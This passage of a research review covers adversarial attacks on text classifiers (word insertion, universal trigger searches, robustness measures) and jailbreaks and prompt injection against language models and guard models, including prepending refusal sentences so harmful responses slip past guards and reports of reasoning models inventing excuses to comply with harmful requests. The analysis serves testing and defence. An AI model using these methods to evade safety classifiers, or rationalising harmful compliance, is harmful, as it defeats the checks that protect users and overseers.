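Common English words accounted for most of the evasion in five of the seven cases. The median tweet was about 20 words long, so the additions often more than doubled its length, and the hateful words became a small part of the text. The common words are an imperfect control, since some of them may also be more frequent in harmless texts. Even so, the small extra effect of words from the training data suggests that these detectors were mostly vulnerable to dilution.

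The last detector barely changed. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest this is because most of its training tweets were in the "offensive" class. Ordinary words are not evidence that a tweet is offensive, so adding them did not push hateful tweets into that class.

The study is better known for an attack that deleted all the spaces in the text and appended the word "love". For word-based detectors, deleting the spaces turned the whole message into one unknown word, and F1 fell to 0.01 or less with or without "love". For the two character-based detectors, F1 was 0.54 and 0.56 when only the spaces were deleted, and 0.52 and 0.55 when "love" was also added. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a shortcut based on that word. A clean test would have added "love" and left the spaces in place.

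### Using the training data's own words

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, came closer to isolating the effect of word choice. They trained a version of BERT for legal text to flag unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Their data contained 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts, and legal experts had marked about a tenth of the clauses as unfair. They assigned each whole contract to one part of the data so that near-identical clauses from the same contract would not appear in both training and testing.

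The researchers ranked words by their link to the label "fair" and added the top eight to unfair clauses in the test set. The table also includes triggers they found by searching with the model's gradients. For each drop in accuracy, it shows the smallest attack success rate (ASR) consistent with that drop.

| Eight added words or tokens | Accuracy on unfair clauses | Minimum ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
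| Highest PMI | About 76% | 5% |
| Highest LMI | About 60% | 25% |
| Searched triggers | 13–23% | 72–84% |

The PMI words serve as a rough control for length. Adding eight of them caused a drop of only about 4 points, so most of the 20-point drop with LMI words must come from the choice of words. The LMI words were common ones such as "information" and "payment", while the PMI words included "berlin", which few contracts are likely to mention, so a classifier would learn little from it.

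The searched triggers were far more effective, but they required access to the model, while the LMI words required only the training data.

Xu and colleagues then asked 19 people to pick out the altered sentence from four. The LMI words were harder to spot than searched triggers that could include word fragments, which looked like spelling mistakes, but easier to spot than searched triggers with most fragments excluded. This ranking is tentative because the study included only one insertion of LMI words.

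### Changing how the text is written

An attacker who generates text with a language model can change its style throughout instead of adding words. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied a detector trained on human and ChatGPT answers. The ChatGPT answers came from only a few prompts, so the detector could have learned the style those prompts produce rather than signs of machine writing in general.

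To test this, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its answers with human ones, list the differences, and turn each into an instruction, such as to use humour or give detailed examples. They kept the instructions that most reduced the detector's accuracy and repeated the process six times. For the final test, they used 200 inputs from each of three datasets and cut the human, ordinary and altered answers to the same length, so length could not explain the results.

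With the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the attack success rate was 96% on a set of everyday questions, 56% on news articles and 91% on Wikipedia passages. With the March version, it was 47%, 42% and 19%. Park and colleagues also ran the altered texts through two detectors that had not been trained on the same data. On the everyday questions, the June texts evaded one detector 86% of the time and the other 49%. The instructions must therefore have removed some general signs of machine writing, so the 96% overstates the effect of the shortcut.

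Retraining gives better evidence. Park and colleagues trained the detector further on human and ChatGPT answers to 2,000 new questions. The table shows the average probability of "human" that the retrained detector gave to altered machine-written texts, where lower is better.

| Extra training | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 58% |
| Human and ordinary ChatGPT answers | 26% | 9% |
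| Human, ordinary and altered ChatGPT answers | 2% | 0.4% |

For the March version, adding more ordinary answers hardly helped, while adding answers in the altered style nearly solved the problem. One would expect this if the detector had learned the style of a few prompts. For the June version, ordinary answers produced most of the improvement, so a lack of varied prompts explains less of the original failure.

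### When added words change the true label

An insertion counts as evasion only if the text still deserves its original label. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that hate speech meets this condition, because a hateful message remains hateful when friendly words are added. Adding hateful words to a harmless message, however, makes it hateful, so testing for false alarms requires words that are suspicious but harmless in context. When the researchers added a swear word to "I love you" in 2018, the toxicity score from Google's Perspective service rose from 0.02 to 0.77, although the message was still affectionate.

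Xu and colleagues also searched for triggers that make the classifier label fair contract clauses as unfair. One trigger, "not liable whenever", reduced accuracy on fair clauses from 98% to 70%. But a clause that says a company is not liable may really be unfair, so some of these apparent errors could be correct.

In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) measured how often added words mislead a classifier. They found words that had already misled it, added them to the start of other texts, and kept the cases where the prediction changed from right to wrong. Adding "enjoy" to a review that called a film "downright repellent" left the review negative, so the classifier's new prediction was an error. Adding it to "but it could have been worse" arguably made the review positive, so a positive prediction might not be an error.

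Two annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts for each of six tasks, without using the classifier's answers. The table shows how often they agreed with the original label.

| Task | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88% | 75% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 86% | 73% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 90% | 78% |
| Inference (RTE) | 92% | 96% |
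| Inference (MNLI, matched) | 80% | 78% |
| Inference (MNLI, mismatched) | 76% | 83% |

In three tasks, agreement fell by about 12 points, which suggests that roughly one in eight apparent successes had changed the true label. The other three tasks showed no clear problem, and the increases in agreement are probably due to chance, since the annotators labelled different texts in each group. Bayer and colleagues also tried to filter out words that really indicate the label, so insertions made without such a filter could change the true label more often. A tester should have people label a sample of the texts with successful insertions, without seeing the classifier's predictions, and count only those that keep their original label.

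## Searching the model for triggers and comparing them with the data

A tester with access to the model can search for triggers, meaning any added words that change the verdict, and then check whether the training data explain them. This search can find faults that word counts miss, because a ranking of words can only find features that somebody thought to count. Comparing the triggers with the data shows how many of them an attacker could have found from the data alone.

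### How the search works

The best-known method of searching for triggers comes from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). Most attacks alter each text separately, but a universal trigger has to work on almost any text. It therefore reflects a general pattern in the model's behaviour, and anyone who learns the trigger can use it without access to the model.

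The tester chooses a target label, a trigger length and a set of texts with a different correct label. The tester then searches for the trigger words that give the lowest average loss for the target label when placed before every text, which means they make the model most confident in the wrong answer.

Running the model with every word in the vocabulary would be slow, so the search uses a shortcut of its own. The model represents each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient *g* shows how the average loss changes when the embedding of a trigger word moves slightly. For each possible replacement, the search calculates

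estimated change in loss = (*e*(new word) − *e*(current word)) · *g*,

where *e* is a word's embedding. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the current word is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Moving to a word at (1, 2) should change the loss by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and moving to one at (−1, 0.5) should change it by −1.0, so the first word looks better.

The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, which is rarely accurate over the distance between two words. The search therefore runs the model with the most promising candidates and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. It starts from a trigger such as "the the the" and works through the positions, batch after batch, until the trigger stops improving.

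Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on a classifier of film reviews, barring words that express sentiment. The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

### One word in front of the hypothesis

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the hypothesis. They searched for triggers on two neural inference models together, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), and left a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search. DA-ELMo has the same design as DA but uses word vectors that depend on context. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack, averaged over the five best triggers for each correct label.

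| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not searched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5 → 0.8 | 89.5 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.6 |
| Neutral | 84.6 → 3.8 | 79.7 → 16.1 | 83.0 → 19.0 |
| Contradiction | 86.3 → 78.3 | 84.8 → 66.6 | 85.2 → 65.8 |

The triggers worked about as well on DA-ELMo as on DA. A fault in the data would explain this, since all three models were trained on SNLI. The contradiction row is also a rough control, showing that an out-of-place word at the start of a sentence does not by itself ruin the models' predictions.

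However, some of the triggers may have changed the correct answer. Putting "nobody" or "never" in front of a true statement arguably makes it false, and "sad" adds a detail that the premise may not support. This is harder to argue for "championship", but adding it still led DA to label 98% of the entailment pairs neutral.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) searched for triggers that cause a fact-checking model to make errors. One trigger reduced the model's F1 to 0.014, but 8 of the 18 leading triggers were negations such as "nothing", which reversed the claims and so could change the correct label. Effective triggers were harder to find when the search also required the altered claim to stay close in meaning to the original.

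### Do the data explain the triggers?

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by PMI with each label and checked where the triggers ranked. The top 3% of words included all ten triggers they list for contradiction and eight of the ten for neutral, but only four of the ten for entailment. "Conspicuous", one of the entailment triggers, was at the 22nd percentile.

They also tried the reverse, adding the words with the highest PMI for contradiction to entailment pairs without searching the model. DA's accuracy on those pairs fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". "Tv" lowered accuracy the most, even though it is not a negation. An attacker with only the dataset and a word count could have done almost as much damage as one with full access to the model.

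A high PMI did not always make a word an effective trigger. "Joyously" ranks in the top 1% for neutral, but when Wallace and colleagues added it to contradiction pairs, ESIM still labelled 73% of them correctly. They suspect that triggers rarely produce the label "entailment" because the models rely on words shared by the two sentences, and a fixed word cannot increase the overlap in every pair. This does not explain why so few contradictions became neutral. Perhaps many contradictions already contain strong clues that one added word cannot outweigh.

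Word counts explained much less in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question and added it to the paragraph, surrounded by other words. They chose the surrounding words either by searching the model or by taking words with high PMI, which often appear near the answers to that type of question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model, BiDAF, selected exactly the false answer.

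| Question | False answer alone | With high-PMI words, best of 20 attempts | With searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

The high-PMI words helped noticeably only for "who" questions. One reason is that word order matters. Shuffling the words around the answer in a "why" trigger found by search cut its average success from 31.6% to 1.7%. Wallace and colleagues combined the high-PMI words at random, so ranking whole phrases might have worked better.

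Researchers also found a rule that the word ranking could not show. When they shortened every question to its question word, such as "when", the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The model was evidently choosing whatever looked like the right type of answer. This is also a shortcut, but it depends on how the question relates to the paragraph. A word ranking that reveals no shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the model compares two texts.

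### Triggers that the training data do not explain

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, found that the answer also depends on the type of model. They trained three kinds of small network on film reviews, business reviews and news articles. Two were older designs, an LSTM and a convolutional network, and the third had a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism BERT uses to relate words in a text.

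Most triggers for the older designs were words that occurred almost only under the target label. "Appears", for example, was in 11 film reviews, all with the label it triggered. The triggers for self-attention designs showed no such link. "Mess" was in 30 reviews, and only one had the label it triggered.

Li and colleagues then used each of the five film-review words with the highest PMI as a trigger. The success rates were 10% to 50% on the convolutional network, 10% to 20% on the LSTM and zero on the self-attention model. As they define success, these rates can include texts that a model would have misclassified without the trigger, so the LSTM result may be mostly ordinary error. BERT has many self-attention layers, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that it used nine of ten artefacts in MNLI, so the zero does not show that self-attention protects larger models from artefacts.

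Searched triggers succeeded more often against the self-attention model when it used GloVe or FastText, two common sets of word vectors that developers download ready-made. The success rates were 97% or more with these vectors, compared with 43% on film reviews and 15% on business reviews without them. Li and colleagues kept the vectors fixed during training, so the vectors contained nothing from the classifier's own labelled data. Triggers also tended to transfer best between models that used the same vectors.

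A possible explanation is that these vectors place related words close together. A classifier that gives too much weight to one word would then also react to its neighbours, including words that are rare in or absent from the training data. Whatever the mechanism, a tester who searches only the classifier's training set can miss triggers that come from a component trained on other data.

### Finding triggers without any texts

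The search by Wallace and colleagues needs labelled texts to try the triggers on. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) generated these texts from the model itself. They started with the word "the" repeated and used gradients to replace the words until the model was highly confident of a chosen label. The results, which they call class impressions, are strings of words rather than sentences. One for negative film reviews began "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived". They then ran the usual trigger search on these strings.

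For SNLI, 400 generated examples replaced the 9,000 real ones that the earlier method used. Both methods found "nobody" to be the best trigger for entailment pairs, and it cut ESIM's accuracy from 91% to 0.06%. On film reviews, the triggers found without data cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as with triggers found using data. But the triggers included "useless" and "worthless", although Singla and colleagues had tried to exclude sentiment words, so part of the drop may reflect real evidence of a bad review.

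Their comparison with the data covers the words in the class impressions, not the triggers. Ranked by PMI with their label, these words were on average at the 68th to 71st percentile on SNLI and the 74th to 82nd on the other two datasets. Random words would average about the 50th. The link is real but much weaker than the one Wallace and colleagues found for their contradiction triggers.

Even so, some words from the class impressions worked as triggers without further search. Adding words from the neutral and contradiction impressions to entailment pairs cut ESIM's accuracy from 91% to between 0.1% and 9%. Singla and colleagues conclude that mining either the dataset or a well-trained model can uncover triggers. Releasing a model can therefore reveal the artefacts in its training data even if the developer keeps those data private.

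### Measuring a model's weakness to single words

A list of triggers does not show how vulnerable a model is overall. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, propose a measure based on replacing a word rather than adding one. For each word *w* in the vocabulary, κ(*w*) is the share of correctly labelled texts in which *w* can change the verdict by replacing some other word, at whichever position works. The robustness of the model is then

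ρ = 1 − average of κ(*w*) over the vocabulary.

Calculating ρ exactly requires trying every word at every position in every text. For BERT, this took 197 hours on one graphics processor for a news dataset and 115 hours for film reviews. The exact values of ρ were 90.9% and 83.8%, so an average word could change the verdict on 9.1% of the news texts and 16.2% of the reviews. A word in the most effective 0.1% could change the verdict on up to 38.7% of the news texts and 49.4% of the reviews.

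Xu and colleagues also developed a faster method that uses gradients to choose which replacements to test. It misses some replacements that would work, so it gives an upper limit for ρ. Their attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ, tries them at different positions and keeps the most fluent result that stays close to the original text. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Dataset | BERT: accuracy | BERT: ρ | BERT: attack success | DistilBERT: accuracy | DistilBERT: ρ | DistilBERT: attack success |
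|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG) | 93.7 | 91.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 89.9 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 87.7 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 73.2 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.6 | 74.7 | 82.1 | 78.7 | 75.8 | 85.1 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 | 72.6 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 94.2 |

The hate-speech version of BERT had the highest accuracy of the four and the lowest ρ, so ordinary accuracy is again a poor indicator of robustness. A high ρ doesn't guarantee robustness either, because it describes an average word, while an attacker can try the best 50. If each of 50 words changed the verdict on an independent 9% of texts, at least one would work on 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or 99%, of them. Real words overlap in the texts they affect, which lowers the figure, but the attack still succeeded on 83% of the news texts.

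The measure also counts changes that a good classifier should make. Replacing "good" with "bad" should change the verdict on many reviews, so even a perfect sentiment classifier would score below 100%. The attack has the same problem to a lesser degree: people who checked its altered texts judged that 87% of the news texts and 93% of the MR reviews kept their original label. Multiplying by these shares reduces the attack's success rates against BERT to roughly 72% on news and 87% on MR.

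Xu and colleagues mention that inserting "online" repeatedly caused the classifier to label business news as technology news. This looks like an artefact, and a tester could check by comparing κ with PMI across the vocabulary. Words that score high on both are the most likely to be artefacts. A high κ with a low PMI suggests another cause, such as the word vectors or the loss of the replaced word.

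### Small language models as classifiers

Many developers now classify texts by asking a general language model for a label. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) tested Wallace and colleagues' method on one such model, Qwen2-1.5B, with four tokens added after the text. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 points on five tasks. The drop on SNLI's entailment pairs in 2019 was far larger, but that figure covers a single label, while the newer ones cover whole datasets.

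A different search lowered accuracy more on four of the five tasks. It started with a probability for every token at each position, sampled suffixes, and raised the probabilities of tokens in suffixes that made the correct label less likely. This requires the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. Accuracy fell by 14 points on film reviews and by 46 on paraphrase recognition.

The 46-point drop recurs on that task for all three models in the study and for several suffixes, which suggests that the models had begun giving the same answer to every question. That would be a serious failure, but it need not involve any word that the models associate with a label. The models also received no labelled examples for these tasks during the test, so the tester has no obvious training set in which to look for the cause.

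In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) studied the same three models with a gradient-based search that optimises a blend of tokens, then converts it into real ones. They excluded the label words from the suffix so that it could not simply state an answer. They report that a suffix learned on one model also lowered accuracy on the others.

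Universal triggers do not work equally well on all models. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026), they had only a weak effect on a text-to-text model, while replacements chosen separately for each input raised its loss by 16% on average. The search for universal triggers used only 80 examples, so a more extensive search might have found stronger ones.

The most recent evidence shows that attackers do not need white-box access. *FlipJev* (2026) describes a black-box search against Jev, a model that makes decisions about documents. For each of nine datasets, the search tried up to 5,000 candidates to find one suffix. When tested on documents not used in the search, the suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

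A separate search for each document, with 2,000 queries per document, changed only 32% of the classifications. The universal search probably did better only because it was more thorough, since a tailored attack should otherwise beat a general one. A tester who tries only tailored attacks can therefore underestimate the risk.

### Which route to take

Ranking words requires labelled text that resembles the training data, but no access to the model. A gradient search requires access to the model's internals, and a black-box search requires many queries. An attacker who has neither can search a surrogate model and hope that the triggers transfer to the target, as they did between the SNLI models.

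Ranking also takes much less computation, because it needs only one pass through the data and the same counts serve for every label. A search runs the model many times and must be repeated for each target label and after retraining, but it tests the model itself.

Searched triggers often look stranger than words taken from a ranking. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the way the original method updates each word of a longer trigger separately, which produces nonsensical phrases. Ranked words are ones that people use, though a string of them is not natural either. In the test with contract clauses, readers spotted common words chosen by LMI more easily than some searched triggers, so neither method reliably produces text that readers won't notice.

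An automatic filter can block a universal trigger once a defender has found it, because the string is the same in every message. A black-box search for a trigger may be noticed even earlier, because it sends thousands of similar queries. An attacker with a ranking can rotate among many interchangeable words, and blocking them all would also block ordinary messages. A tester who finds a trigger should therefore look up its words in the ranking before blocking it. If they rank high, the words next to them on the list probably work too.

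## Telling a dataset shortcut from a jailbreak

Adding a sentence to a harmful message can get it past an AI system for different reasons. A specialised classifier may have been trained on data that linked the sentence's words to harmless texts, which the developer can fix by changing the data or the training. A general language model may instead have followed the sentence as an instruction, in which case balancing how often words appear under each label would not address the cause. Finding a trigger by search does not show which of these happened, because the training data explain triggers well in some tasks and only partly in others.

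### A wrong label or an unwanted action

Evasion makes a classifier give the wrong label, whereas a jailbreak gets a general model to use an ability that its developer tried to restrict (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023). The model's answer to a jailbreak may be accurate, which can make it more dangerous.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two causes of jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a request in which refusing conflicts with the other two aims. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's general training covers much more varied text than its safety training, so the model can interpret some kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover.

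To test these ideas, they sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests and Claude with none. The most effective single attack on each model raised the rate to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and for every request at least one of 28 attacks worked.

One set of added instructions got GPT-4 to comply with 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions' meaning, the rate fell to zero, so the model must have responded to that meaning and not just to the vocabulary. The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests in an unusual format. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to these requests. It complied with 34% of them, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% because it usually could not understand them.

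### What later research has changed

Recent papers still use the two causes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces one kind of jailbreak to a conflict between continuing a text and refusing, and locates that conflict at the level of attention heads.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal signal for harmfulness differs from its signal for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

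Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used this separation to compare three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated each signal from the difference between the model's average internal state on 300 harmful requests and on 300 harmless ones. The first kind of jailbreak suppressed only the refusal signal, the second only the harm signal, and the third both. Some of the harm signal returned once the model had started writing its response and was already complying. Only the first kind clearly fits a model that detects harm and complies anyway. The other two look more like a classifier's mistake, at least while the model is reading the request.

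*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a finding that is harder to fit into the 2023 account. Models that had complied with under 5% of harmful requests complied with 60% to 95% after training on harmless reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. In 20% to 60% of the cases where the trained models complied, their reasoning included an excuse for doing so, such as a supposed educational purpose. One of these models was trained on only 1,000 examples, and the usual phrases in the excuses did not appear in them, so counting words in the training data would not have predicted the failure.

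### Knowledge, success and transfer

To exploit a shortcut, an attacker needs to know which words the classifier links to which label, and can learn this from similar data or by querying the classifier. The jailbreak attackers in Wei and colleagues' study couldn't see the model's weights or training data, and mainly needed an idea of what the model could understand and which instructions it would follow. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that people were still finding stronger jailbreaks than automated searches were, whereas gradient searches had long outperformed people at attacking classifiers.

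Success is also easier to define for an attack on a classifier, which must change the predicted label while the text still deserves the original one. A jailbreak can change the input in any way, because the developer wants no input to produce a harmful response. But Rando and colleagues note that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Wei and colleagues sorted responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but did not check whether the answers were accurate.

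A general model may also answer the same request differently each time. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) therefore collected ten responses to each request and recorded the average and highest harm scores.

Both kinds of attack can carry over to other models. Shortcut attacks, such as the SNLI triggers, do so largely because models learn the same regularities from the same data. The early evidence for jailbreaks was mixed. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used a search descended from the one by Wallace and colleagues and tried the resulting triggers on 13 open models. Triggers found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or the reverse. Models that had learned safety from people's preferences between answers were much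 harder to attack than models that had only learned to imitate safe answers.

Angell and colleagues tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 models. They measured how similar two models were by comparing which harmless prompts each represented as close together. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all pairs of very similar models, and sometimes between dissimilar ones. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar and made jailbreaks transfer better.

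They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training. The imitation experiment is good evidence that similarity between the models matters, because they varied it deliberately. But it doesn't show that the flaw is independent of training data, since they created the similarity by training one model on the other's answers.

### When a general model acts as the classifier

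In zero-shot classification, a general model labels texts without being given any labelled examples. It can misread the evidence in a text, and it can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which is called prompt injection.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested both weaknesses in GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. For the rewording attack, one language model explained the classifier's verdict, another planned changes, a third rewrote the text and a fourth checked that the meaning stayed similar. The attack could use up to eight rounds of feedback. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

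| Task | Llama 3: hidden instructions | Llama 3: rewording | GPT-4o: hidden instructions | GPT-4o: rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 38 | 64 | 0 | 52 |
| A second spam dataset | 67 | 61 | 1 | 47 |
| Hate speech | 100 | 99 | 2 | 97 |
| Toxic comments | 44 | 86 | 0 | 75 |
| Fake news | 100 | 100 | 6 | 65 |

According to Sultana and colleagues, GPT-4o resisted hidden instructions because it was trained to give the developer's instructions priority over text from users. That training did little to protect it against rewording. The two attacks also needed different defences, because a simple check by a language model caught every successful set of hidden instructions it was tested on, with no false alarms, but missed at least 92% of the reworded texts.

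The rewording figures are probably too high, because a language model judged whether each text had kept its meaning. Sultana and colleagues noticed that many reworded hateful texts were less aggressive and that reworded spam often lost its links and phone numbers. For some of those texts, the new label may have been correct.

Even the genuine errors are hard to trace to a dataset, because the models were trained only on general data, which is too large and too poorly documented for the usual word counts. An older attack that used typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, but it did not look for words linked to a label, so its low success rate does not rule out shortcuts.

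The wording of the developer's prompt can also cause errors. Qian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) that minor changes to the prompt can greatly change a zero-shot classifier's performance. A tester should therefore repeat an attack with several versions of the prompt. If the attack works with only one, that version's wording may be the cause.

Zero-shot classification can be more robust than training a small classifier on top of the same model. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) disguised mathematics problems by changing their words, structure or genre. On two Qwen3 models, trained classifiers became much less accurate, while training-free methods still partly worked on the first two disguises. GPT-5 scored 98% on both of those, but only 64% when the genre changed. General models therefore have fewer such weaknesses, but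 still have some.

### When a classifier guards a general model

Many systems put a specialised classifier in front of a general model to block harmful requests. An attack then has to get past the classifier and still be intelligible to the model. Rewriting a request beyond recognition may get it past the classifier but leave the model unable to interpret it.

Testing the classifier and the general model separately can't show how often an attack gets through both. Suppose a tester alters 100 harmful requests, the classifier passes 60 of them, and the general model, tested alone, complies with 50. Between 10 and 50 requests could then succeed against the whole system. The number will be near 10 if the changes that get a request past the classifier also make it hard for the model to interpret, and near 50 if the model can still interpret the requests the classifier missed. To find the actual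 number, the tester has to run every altered request through both.

Wei and colleagues expected the worse outcome when the classifier is much weaker than the model, because a classifier cannot detect harm in a format it cannot read. They argued that safeguards therefore need to be about as capable as the models they protect. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives some hope that smaller safeguards could work. It shows a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that also worked on one with 125 million parameters, and explores using small models' responses to spot attacks early. This approach can only catch attacks that the small model understands well enough to follow.

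These failures need different fixes. Better training data may help if the classifier passes a request because of a misleading word, but rebalancing words already in the training data will not help if the classifier can't process the request's text.

### Tests that separate the causes

The easiest test is to train a simple word-count model on the same data and see whether the suspect words change its output too. If they do, a pattern in the data is enough to explain the effect. The closest published evidence is *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which studied detectors that use a language model's internal state to recognise malicious requests. The detectors were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but a naive Bayes model using short word sequences reached 84% to 100%.

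Two models can get similar scores by using different patterns, so the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The detectors correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased a subset of them, the detectors labelled 83% to 100% of that subset correctly, which shows that they had been using sentence structure as a shortcut. The idea of comparing how one particular word affects the two models is inferred from this work, and the researchers did not test it.

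Shuffling the added words is another easy test, but its use for this diagnosis also rests on inference. Shuffling usually destroys an instruction, so an effect that survives it suggests a shortcut based on single words. The loss of the effect is much weaker evidence of a jailbreak, because shuffling also nearly disabled a trigger for a reading-comprehension model that had never learned to follow instructions.

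A tester can also check whether the weakness comes from the dataset or the model's design. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, did something close to this with guard models, which check a general model's responses for harm. In one training set, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "harmless", as were more than 99% of those in another, GR-Train. A guard could therefore learn that a response containing a refusal is harmless, even if harmful content follows.

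They added one of three refusal sentences, or one of three neutral sentences, to the start of harmful responses. The table gives their results as attack success rates, counting an attack as successful if any of the three sentences worked.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentence | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 56% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 29% | 7% |
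| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 21% | 8% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 8% | 7% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 8% | 5% |

Aegis2 includes a wider range of safe responses, and the guards trained on it barely reacted to the refusals. This supports the dataset shortcut explanation, though the guards also differ in other ways. Results from the two sizes of GuardReasoner suggest that the model matters too. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on each dataset, and then several models on one dataset.

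The last test is whether the effect depends on the model reading the words as an instruction. The tester reverses the command, or turns it into a report of what someone else said, while keeping as many of the words as possible. Wei and colleagues' reversal is published support for this test on general models, but applying it to a specialised classifier is an inference. If the effect remains, a shortcut is more likely. If it disappears, the model may have obeyed the command, but the change in wording could also have broken up a phrase that acted as a shortcut. For example, the guard model WildGuard reacted much more strongly to a complete refusal than to its first few words, although a refusal gives no instruction.

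The tester can also ask a general model to label the request in a separate conversation. If the model labels it harmful there but complied with it before, the failure was probably not a simple labelling error. This is also an inference, although *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that the reasoning models it studied remained aware of safety when they complied.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

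Dataset shortcuts and jailbreaks both depend on gaps in training data, so a jailbreak is arguably just a shortcut in a larger model. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this view. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to be safe with a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The model then resisted 99.9% of harmful requests but refused 74% of harmless ones across three test sets, up from 2% before training. Certain words now triggered refusals whatever the request meant. The model's safety also depended partly on the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message.

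To weaken these shortcuts, they added harmless requests that contained the same sensitive words and trained the model to respond the same way without the usual formatting. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 31%. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak rose from 92.7% to 97.7%, although resistance on the main set of harmful requests fell slightly, to 97.1%. Some of the model's weakness to jailbreaks therefore seems to have come from shortcuts in its safety training, though the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

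The other evidence is harder to explain this way. Reversing an instruction changed GPT-4's behaviour completely, and one of the three jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues studied left the harm signal intact. Their fix trained models so that signs of harm also triggered refusal. It cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of about 4.7 on two models, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The fix also included ordinary training on refusals, so the link between harm and refusal may not explain all of the improvement.

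The objection is therefore mostly right about mismatched generalisation, where more varied training examples are a sensible fix for either kind of model. It is much weaker for competing objectives, because a model that already detects the harm needs to learn to act on it. A specialised classifier that only outputs a label has no competing instruction, so its developer can reasonably start with the data. A developer who uses a general model as a classifier has to test for both problems.

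## Testing across datasets: detectors of malicious prompts

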